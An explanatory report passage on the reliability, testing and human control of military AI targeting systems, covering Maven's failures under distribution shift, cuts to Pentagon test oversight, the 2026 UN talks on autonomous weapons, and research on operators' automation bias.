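Recognition aboard a drone is even harder. According to Bateman and Manson, engineers adapted Maven algorithms to recognise Chinese ships from drones, and the algorithms sometimes identified a destroyer. The effort partly "fell flat", in Manson's words, because the software was very difficult to fit to many kinds of drone.

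### How evidence expires

The gap between Afghanistan and the Philippines is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train and test a program and the data it encounters in use. In the Philippines, people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Similarly, a 2026 paper by ARI, an American advocacy group, says that a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would perform poorly in Russia or Germany. The paper warns that such a program can be both confident and wrong without giving its operator any signal.

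Shift can also occur within one war. When American staff used Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, the software's algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The developers had few reasons to photograph such tanks when they tested the software.

A commander can see that terrain is new and ask whether anyone tested the weapon there, but deception is harder to notice. In late 2020, soldiers and marines on an exercise called Scarlet Dragon used satellite pictures and an algorithm to identify an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The trial was reasonable evidence that the algorithm could find something shaped like a tank, but no evidence that it could tell a real tank from an inflatable decoy, which an enemy can also buy.

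An adapting enemy also undermines the rule of three, which assumes that the failure rate stays the same. Enemies use camouflage and decoys to try to raise it. Once an enemy finds a reliable way to fool a recogniser, they will use it repeatedly, and 3,000 trials without a failure the month before give no upper bound on how often it will work. The ministry therefore wants risk analyses to consider deliberate interference, including misleading inputs and "poisoned" data, which an enemy has tampered with before the software learns from it.

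Retraining can repair some of the damage, but it creates a different program. JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after each update, because a program that learns something new may lose an old skill, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The previous version's good record is still relevant, but strictly speaking the count of clean trials restarts at zero.

In Ukraine, American staff gathered more satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. Manson told Bateman that the software then started to find things, so the retraining seems to have helped. But one night is too short for extensive field trials. In that time, developers can run the program on thousands of stored pictures to check whether it can still recognize what it could before. They learn much less about how well it works in the new conditions, because their only pictures of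 those conditions may be the ones they just used for training.

A claim that a weapon is trustworthy therefore needs to state when it stops holding, as well as the weapon's failure rate. JSP 936 requires users to monitor both the environment and the AI's performance, so that they notice when the weapon leaves its approved conditions. Darkness and snow are fairly easy to notice, but a new kind of decoy is much harder.

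### Who checks the evidence

Manufacturers want to sell weapons and the armed services want to receive them, so an independent judge of the tests is valuable. In the United States, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) does this job by overseeing tests of whether weapons work as intended before troops get them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy calls for realistic testing, but an office with too few people can examine only some of the results.

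In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Washington Times, 2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Posts for land warfare fell from 19 to 4, then rose only to 5. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although several factors contributed.

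GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's concern that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". DOT&E's acting director gave a more favourable account in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it continued to ensure adequate testing and to provide rigorous, independent evaluations. Both accounts could be accurate if the office still does good work but oversees fewer programmes.

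GAO's figures, which cover all kinds of weapons, show that the office has less capacity. They are not evidence that an inadequately tested AI weapon has reached troops. Still, the office lost capacity at a bad time. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that weapons testers are hard to replace. The article adds that AI and complex software will increase the need for them. In 2026 the Pentagon also made Maven an official programme and pushed the services to adopt it by September.

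Weapons on the fast track may get the least scrutiny. The Pentagon's "middle tier" of acquisition skips some traditional steps, and its testing office, DOT&E, received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand oversight of such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO has since questioned whether explicit requirements are needed to ensure that the office oversees them at all.

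ARI proposes that Congress require AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a document describing its training data, known failures and appropriate uses. A commander could learn from it much of what they need to know about the original version. But the certification cannot cover later updates or a new theatre of war, so it would have to be renewed.

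Britain's rules on military AI, JSP 936, distinguish what projects "must" do from what they "should" do. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major organisation in the ministry had appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance by 2025. These officers can insist on better tests, but they are less independent than an outside office because they belong to the organisations whose projects they oversee.

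The ministry has also published a handbook for suppliers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the handbook calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model, and suppliers have to repeat the assurance process in a cycle. The ministry promises to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the November 2024 version is due for review by November 2026. In the UK government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), ministers say that the capabilities of AI models now double every four months. If so, a model could change greatly between reviews. Test results for a particular model will go out of date, even though principles such as keeping verification data separate should still apply.

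### Can field use supply the missing evidence?

The case for fielding a system early and learning from its use is fairly strong, since trials are expensive and never quite resemble war. Operations provide real terrain, real enemies and far more examples than any test range. Maven improved in Somalia and Ukraine because people used it there and saw its faults.

Learning from a weapon's use requires checking whether each of its software's labels was right, but a strike tends to destroy the evidence. Investigators may be able to recognise a burnt-out launcher, but they may never establish whether a dead man was a fighter. They also have little reason to examine trucks that the software did not flag, so they rarely record the launchers it missed. Worse, if staff log every truck they hit as a destroyed launcher because the software labelled it one, the software will appear right every time.

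Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes and later finds out what 200 of them hit, and all 200 hit real launchers. If those 200 were a random sample, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1.5 per cent. But investigators are likely to learn most about the strikes that are easiest to check, such as those on isolated vehicles in territory their side later captures. The 200 successes are then weak evidence about the other 800 strikes, which may include most of those in towns.

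Investigations also need staff. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, from ten people to one. Weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, where old target data appears to have been at fault, members of Congress were still waiting for an official explanation, and a mistaken strike on a single truck would attract far less attention.

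Learning how often a weapon fails is also more dangerous in war than on a test range. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 per cent will fail about three times in its first 300 uses. On a test range those failures might waste some ammunition, but in a war they can kill civilians.

A safer way to test the software in the field is to have it label what it sees while people select targets without using its labels, and to compare the two afterwards. This provides evidence from local conditions before anyone's life depends on the software. It works well for detecting a large drop in performance, such as the one in the Philippines, but it cannot establish a very low failure rate if the only reference is the analysts' judgement. If analysts are right 84 per cent of the time, as in the Maven tests, even a perfect recogniser would disagree with them in about one case in six. To measure rare errors,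 testers need targets whose identity they know for certain, either because they placed the targets themselves or because someone went to check.

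## How reliability supports human control, and what the rules require

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon controls its effects mainly by setting limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the duration. To choose good limits, the commander has to foresee how the weapon will behave within them.

Suppose a circling munition watches the road past the farmhouse for rocket launchers. Twenty ordinary trucks pass every hour. The munition mistakes one truck in a hundred for a launcher in clear weather, and one in ten in haze. If no real launcher appears and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the munition attacks a truck is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, where *e* is the error rate and *n* is the number of trucks that pass.

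| Time over the road | Trucks that pass | Chance of attacking a truck in clear weather | Chance in haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 1 hour | 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

In clear weather, a commander who shortens the flight from five hours to nine minutes cuts the risk from 63 to 3 per cent. In haze, nine minutes over the road are more dangerous than an hour in clear weather. A commander who doesn't know that haze matters can still set a nine-minute limit, but it will protect the truck drivers much less than she believes.

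### Two weapons and the rain

Reliability is how often a system performs its intended function correctly under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what the system will do in a particular situation. A weapon can have more of one and less of the other.

Suppose weapon A fails in 5 per cent of uses, and all its failures happen in heavy rain. Weapon B fails in 1 per cent of uses, and nobody has found a pattern. If a force uses each weapon 1,000 times in all weathers, A will fail about 50 times and B about 10 times, so B is more reliable. But the commander can prevent A's failures by not using it in heavy rain, while she has no way to predict which uses of B will fail.

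This advantage depends on the weather forecast. If forecasts miss one in ten of the storms that would make A fail, about 5 failures remain. If they miss one in five, 10 remain, and A is no better than B. Keeping A on the ground also means giving up at least 50 missions, some of which may matter a great deal. Showing that only rain makes A fail also requires enough trials in other conditions.

A commander can still have some control over B. Even if she cannot foresee when it will fail, she may be able to limit the harm from a failure, for instance by using it only over open sea, where a stray munition would probably hit water. In a town she cannot limit the harm this way, and can only decide whether a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong building is acceptable.

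Predictability isn't enough by itself, since a weapon that never works is perfectly predictable. But a very reliable weapon is also somewhat predictable. If it works 9,999 times in 10,000, a user who always expects it to work will almost never be wrong.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask how people can control a machine that acts while nobody is steering it. They propose two conditions:

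- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for them.

Suppose a commander decides to attack a launcher because the house beside it is empty. If a family comes home, her reason no longer holds. A munition that recognises only the shape of a launcher will attack anyway, so it does not track her reason. It would track her reason if a crew watched the door and could call it off. A short time limit might also work, since a family an hour's walk away could hardly get home during a nine-minute flight.

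The two conditions help explain what rubber-stamp approval lacks. Pressing an approval button is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet either condition. An officer who would approve every nomination, correct or not, contributes nothing to tracking. If he also does not know how the software fails, he cannot be the person tracing requires.

The two conditions are harder to use as a test. A weapon that faithfully served a commander who wanted to terrorise a village would respond to his reasons, so the result depends on which reasons count as relevant, and people disagree about that. Both conditions also come in degrees. An inspector could use them to say that one design allows more control than another, but would struggle to say how much is enough. Weapon B raises a further difficulty because an engineer may understand very well that it fails once in a hundred uses, which partly meets the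 tracing condition, but when it fails, its behaviour responds to nobody's reasons.

### Trust within limits

Engineers tend to discuss how people relate to military AI in terms of trust, while lawyers and diplomats discuss it in terms of control. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Tim McFarland finds that regulators hardly ever mention trust and that existing law barely addresses how people must relate to the weapons they operate.

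McFarland draws on research on organisations for two possible views of how trust and control relate. In one, they are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee less checks on them more. In the other, they complement each other, and both help the manager run the relationship. For weapons, McFarland suggests that the law should set limits without interfering too much in how a system stays within them. Designers should then make sure that operators never need to trust the system beyond those limits.

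For example, a force might confine a munition to a two-kilometre square for 30 minutes and fit a separate device that ends the flight at the boundary or when time runs out. The operator still has to trust the munition's software to find a sensible route inside the square, but relies on the separate device to keep the munition from reaching a village outside it.

The division works well for area and duration, because engineers can enforce those limits with a navigation receiver and a clock, which are much easier to test than an image recogniser. It works less well for target type, because the recogniser itself has to enforce a limit such as "attack only launchers". An operator who relies on that limit is trusting the component it was supposed to restrain. McFarland's scheme therefore protects people outside the permitted area better than people inside it.

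### Control in advance or at the moment of attack

If limits set in advance provide so much of the human control over a weapon, a last-minute approval may matter less than people assume. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues this in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

Santoro imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They judge it by how it moves, when, and what it passes. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on an intuition shaped by stress and fatigue. Some people object that combat is too varied for any model to learn. Santoro replies that a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too new for one person with seconds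 to decide.

Santoro's better argument is about the balance between two errors: letting through a van carrying explosives and firing on a van carrying a family. Soldiers who make the first error less often will make the second more often. He wants leaders to choose this balance beforehand and answer for it. Otherwise two platoons may choose differently, and civilians on neighbouring roads will face different risks without anyone having decided that they should.

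He would still have people at the front watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, such as a sudden change in what it attacks, and step in if they saw any. He would also extend the military's distinctions between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing to the engineers who build a system and the officials who buy it.

Much of this depends on Santoro's stated premise that the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". When that is true, he is probably right that a hurried override adds little. But an operator may have heard by telephone that a white van belongs to the local midwife, and choosing error rates carefully at the design stage would not give the model that fact. Monitoring for patterns is also a poor substitute for checking individual strikes, because a pattern usually appears only after several mistakes.

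In *Trust in AI* (2022), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill also consider it inadequate to insist on meaningful human control. Santoro looks mainly to designers for a replacement, but Balis and O'Neill want armed forces to change their training, headquarters and command structures so that commanders understand AI well enough to work with it and challenge it. They write mostly about the use of AI in command decisions, and they doubt that more oversight of the technology would prevent its misuse. Their paper builds on an earlier report by QinetiQ, a defence technology company with an interest in military adoption of AI.

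In October 2026 the Modern War Institute published the opposite case to Santoro's. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours into the fighting, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

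Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. Ramos says a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean or at high altitude, but not in close ground combat.

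Ramos's story is odd evidence for this conclusion, because human judgement at the moment of attack failed. All his sources agreed and were wrong, and he himself says that an AI system that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The episode supports giving the person better information, but not his further claim that more data and computing power will never let a machine judge such scenes. It does illustrate tracing rather well, since Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

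Santoro and Ramos partly have different places in mind. Far out at sea, a reviewer looking at the same radar data the weapon uses has little to add. In a village, the facts that make an attack lawful can change within minutes, and somebody nearby may know that they have. Approval at the moment of attack is therefore most valuable when the reviewer can get information the weapon lacks and can use it in time. Where the reviewer can do neither, tighter limits or a decision not to launch would protect civilians better. Good design matters in both places, because even a well-informed reviewer will miss some errors if the software produces too many.

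### American and British policy

American policy does not specify when a person must exercise judgement. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, number 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Santoro notes that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person in the loop for every attack.

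The directive is more definite about limits. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Testers must show that it works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive thus relies heavily on people foreseeing what a weapon will do, and leaves officials to decide how much judgement is "appropriate" for each one. By late September, the Pentagon had not released the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS.

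The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, although it is not legally binding. Under one of its clauses, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

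The clause usefully covers people who approve the use of these weapons as well as those who operate them. But it depends on training and sets no minimum for the time or information a reviewer must have, so an officer who understands automation bias could still have only ten seconds to look at a target.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* similarly requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand.

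Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Since the 2022 statement already allows control through parameters, the change may be smaller than it sounds, unless the officials meant stricter internal rules.

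The official's remark explains why keeping a person in the loop might put Britain at a disadvantage, but it is not evidence that a machine would choose targets well. The war in Ukraine provides a more specific military argument. Semafor reports that drones there increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. An operator then cannot approve each attack, so a force has to choose between an autonomous attack and no attack.

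If Britain relaxes its rules, knowing what its weapons hit will matter more. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants states to set some limits in a treaty instead of leaving them all to commanders. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships.

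The second proposal would exclude objects that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon launched while the soldiers are aboard might hit the bus after they have left and it has returned to civilian use.

A person's legal status can change even faster than a bus's. A soldier who surrenders or is wounded between launch and attack is protected by law from then on. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violating the law. It also worries that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups or criminals would obtain them.

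In effect, the ICRC would allow only those target types whose status a commander can most easily foresee. A tank will almost certainly still be a military target in an hour, but a man with a rifle may have put it down by then. The restriction would put armed forces at a disadvantage, especially if jamming prevented them from using remotely controlled weapons against infantry. Limits on area and duration would still be needed, because a tank can park beside a school.

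### The dispute over two words

States discuss these proposals under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

The group's draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked delegates what this phrase implied, and whether they accepted that in some situations people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected and engaged a target.

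The July 2026 draft contained several provisions meant to ensure that people could foresee a weapon's effects. According to the ICRC, it banned the use of weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. States would have to test weapons in realistic and varied environments, and ensure that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable. The ICRC called these requirements essential to making human control meaningful.

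Delegates in Geneva argued in early September over the draft's references to predictability and reliability. According to an automatic, unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine said that any responsible user of autonomous weapons must want them to be predictable and reliable, so the draft reflected "ordinary common sense". Peru and Mexico also wanted to keep the terms. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard states would have to meet.

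Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. "Traceable", for instance, usually refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not to finding the person accountable for a weapon. Britain suggested adding "sufficiently" before "predictable" rather than dropping the term, and Australia proposed "adequately". Australia wanted a weapon to be predictable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law.

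On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed law. He kept the paragraph because it mattered to many states, and added explanations of what the terms meant, according to a United Nations transcript. That afternoon Chile complained that the new draft had already weakened explainability, according to the UN transcript of the session.

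### What the September report kept and dropped

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of that week. The text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, has described most of the changes. IANS, relaying the Washington Post, describes another, which concerns human review of targets.

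| Subject | Earlier drafts in 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human judgement and control | Kept |
| Predictability and reliability | Required | Removed |
| Explainability and traceability | Required | Removed |
| Human review, before an attack, of targets identified by AI | Required | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | References removed |
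| Law that applies | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |

The report may still contain some of the idea behind predictability, without the word. Presenting it the following week, In den Bosch said its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The statement appears in the transcript of a preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Understanding is a weaker requirement than prediction, because an engineer could understand weapon B's failure rate and the damage each failure might do, and still be unable to tell which use would go wrong.

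The wording on control may also have shifted. During the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But on the last day, Turkey's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", and In den Bosch used the same order afterwards. Read literally, that phrase does not require the control to be human. Human Rights Watch still describes the report as affirming human control, so the difference may matter only if lawyers later argue over the phrase.

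According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate also said that the report's references to control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon. If other states read the report the same way, much of the control will consist of decisions made before launch. Those decisions depend on the weapon being predictable and reliable, but the negotiators removed both requirements.

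The group did settle one question of definition, and In den Bosch recorded the understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The understanding also distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class of targets in almost the same way as the American directive.

### American and Russian reasons

According to the Washington Post report relayed by IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria has complained more discreetly that "a few delegations" introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Neither the US State Department nor the Russian Foreign Ministry answered the Post's questions, so the two countries' reasons have to be inferred from what their delegates said in open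 meetings.

The American delegate said on 3 September that the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear when it was describing something else. "Predictable" and "reliable" are open to that objection because they are engineering terms. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. These statements explain why the two governments were generally reluctant to accept new standards, but not why they wanted these particular words removed.

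The American objection has some force, because a requirement that weapons be "reliable" would be hard to apply if it didn't indicate how reliable. The Australian proposal largely answers this, since it would require a weapon to be predictable enough for its users to keep its effects within the law. International law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and removing the words does not change that. But states have lost an agreed statement of what a weapon must be like for its users to comply, which a weapons reviewer could have turned into tests.

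### The two-year mandate

The September report is not a treaty, and its future depended on a conference of the CCW's parties from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's parties, or 55 per cent of them. A majority is not enough, because the parties decide by consensus.

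The conference ran through the night and ended in a compromise on Saturday morning. A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but ThePrint reports that In den Bosch had already expected states to miss that deadline.

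Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition to a negotiating mandate and delayed the talks from the first day. American delegates hesitated to accept a binding treaty but, according to diplomats at the talks, sought a compromise. The report also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that favoured a non-binding agreement.

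The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution, approved the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the new mandate requires the expert group to work by consensus. A single party can therefore block the return of "predictable" and "reliable" to the text, even if a large majority wants to restore them.

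## Why operators trust a machine too much or too little

A person supervising a weapon can catch its mistakes only by looking for them. Operators make two opposite kinds of error. Automation bias includes both following the machine's output unchecked and missing what it does not flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or more accurate than one's own judgement. Researchers also use the term complacency to mean monitoring a machine too little because it seems to be working.

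### How success reduces checking

Suppose an officer reviews 100 vehicle labels a day and the software gets 10 of them wrong. On the first day she compares every label with the original video and finds all 10 errors. But 90 of her 100 checks only confirmed that the software was right, and she has other work, so she begins to check fewer. The table shows how accurate the software will seem to her, on average, if she counts every unchecked label as correct.

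| Labels she checks | Actual errors | Errors she finds | Error rate as it appears to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

The software is equally bad in every row. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds and the better the software looks, which gives her a reason to check less. She could avoid this mistake by dividing the errors she finds by the labels she has checked, which gives about 10 per cent in every row, but she would have to keep count and pick the labels at random. In many jobs an unnoticed error soon causes visible trouble, which breaks the cycle, but after a strike nobody may ever establish what the weapon hit, so the cycle can continue.

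Luck can also start the cycle. If a program is wrong one time in ten, about one operator in eight will see it get its first 20 labels right, since 0.9^20 is about 0.12.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe an example from driving. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried the company's Autopilot system and reported that he "got so comfortable" with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use. A few weeks later, another driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

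Distrust can sustain itself in a similar way. An officer who sees a wrong label on her first morning may stop opening the software's suggestions, and then she won't see that nine in ten are right. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites research in which people discounted an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. A disaster may correct excessive trust, but excessive distrust is probably harder to discover because somebody has to compare the ignored advice with what happened.

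### Following a wrong prompt and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output even though other available information contradicts it. An officer might accept the label "launcher" for a truck even though the video plainly shows its irrigation pipes. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine did not prompt him, even though other information showed that he needed to. An officer might overlook children in a farmyard because the software drew no box around them.

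In 1992, the aviation psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues measured errors of commission among pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent did so, despite what their instruments showed. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

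There are two main explanations for why operators rely too much on a machine. One is that they save effort by using its output as a shortcut instead of gathering the information themselves. The other is that they believe the machine knows better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the operator knows of the evidence but follows the machine anyway.

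An officer with weak bias doesn't open the video, but might reject the label if he had to open it. An officer with strong bias has seen the pipes and still concludes that the software must have detected something he can't see. Jovchevski and colleagues mention the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 even though they had noticed that some of their displays were wrong. This looks like strong bias. A clearer picture could help the first officer a lot but the second hardly at all.

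Whether operators defer to a machine because they believe in it or because checking takes effort seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to reach. In earlier work, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that people who believed computers were superior were much more likely to obey recommendations that contradicted the data in front of them. In a study published in 2000, the link was fairly weak. They attributed the difference to effort, since attention matters more than belief when people have to look for the information. In target review, checking a label often means opening another video feed or asking another unit, so reluctance to check may matter more than faith in the machine.

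By definition, an officer who approves a wrong nomination shows automation bias only if evidence available to him contradicted it. Some rubber stamps will therefore result from a lack of information, and changing the officer's attitude would not prevent them.

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of error in 1999. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the gauges and prompted them when something needed attention. The gauges were always right, while the computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the computer missed more of the events it failed to announce than volunteers without it did. They also followed some of its wrong prompts, even though these contradicted the gauges and their training.

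Experience does not reliably protect operators from trusting a machine too much. In a 1998 study, Mosier and her colleagues found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Wrong advice from software also made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced followed it most often.

### Steady and unsteady machines

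In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published an experiment on what makes people stop monitoring. Volunteers flew a simple simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

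After about 20 minutes, volunteers with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures than those with the changing one. A system that regularly gets worse reminds people that it can fail. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the system, and they detected failures very well whether it was constant or changing.

A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found the same pattern across later studies, with people making significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin take this to suggest that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, but automation that varies between high and low accuracy is both less steady and less accurate on average, so the comparison doesn't separate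 the effect of accuracy from that of steadiness. In the 1993 experiment, even a steadily poor system made people inattentive, so steadiness probably accounts for part of the effect.

Lyell and Coiera also differ from the 1993 experiment in that they found automation bias in people with only one task, such as radiologists looking for cancer. Relieving a reviewer of other duties would probably help, but an officer who only reviews targets can still follow a wrong label.

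Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in 2010 that automation bias increases when a machine recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when it does not show users its confidence in each case. By that reasoning, software that displays "strike this vehicle" is riskier than software that shows where the vehicle has been.

### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and Clingo tested how people respond to a robot's advice in a simulated drone war. The two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald. Participants briefly saw eight photographs of targets, each marked friend or foe, and then had to decide quickly whether to kill each target with a drone strike. After giving a first answer, they heard a second opinion from an AI, which was random. The Engineer's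 *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI for life and death* reports that two-thirds of participants let the advice influence their decisions, although the researchers had told them the AI could be wrong.

The participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Someone who always followed random advice would be right half the time, so the advice did about as much damage as random advice could. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the drop. Before the simulation, the researchers showed the participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, and in later interviews the participants indicated that they took the decisions seriously.

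Holbrook and his colleagues also varied the adviser's appearance. It made no difference whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen, and making a virtual robot more humanlike had a modest effect.

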